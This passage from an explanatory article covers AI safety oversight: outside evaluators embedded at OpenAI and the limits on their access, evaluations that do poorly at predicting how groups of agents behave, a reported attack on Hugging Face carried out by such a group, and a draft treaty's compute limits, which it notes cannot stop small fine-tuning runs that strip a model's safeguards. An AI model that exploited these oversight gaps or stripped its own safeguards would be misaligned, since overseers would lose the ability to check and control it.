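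Critics told NPR that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

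Employees may hesitate to talk in any case. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it described as mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and let the United States and China supply the auditors, whereas each company now chooses its own.

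Even with full access, evaluators could not be sure that a model is safe. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that evaluations are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models. Such a group carried out the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators will probably be more useful for informing outsiders of incidents sooner than for predicting them. They also have no power to stop a training run, so their influence depends on what they publish and on whether a government or the public reacts.

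### Models with public weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone can see the release and test the model. This makes its abilities easier to study than those of a model kept inside a company, but nobody can see all of its uses. Companies that rent out chips could refuse customers or keep records for investigators, but they can't do this when people run models on their own hardware.

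Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, many of them with public weights. They do not think anyone could prevent people from using these models, so their draft limits only further training, to 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, could do that much training in about 73 days. The limit might prevent major improvements to a released model, but not the small amount of training that can remove its safeguards.
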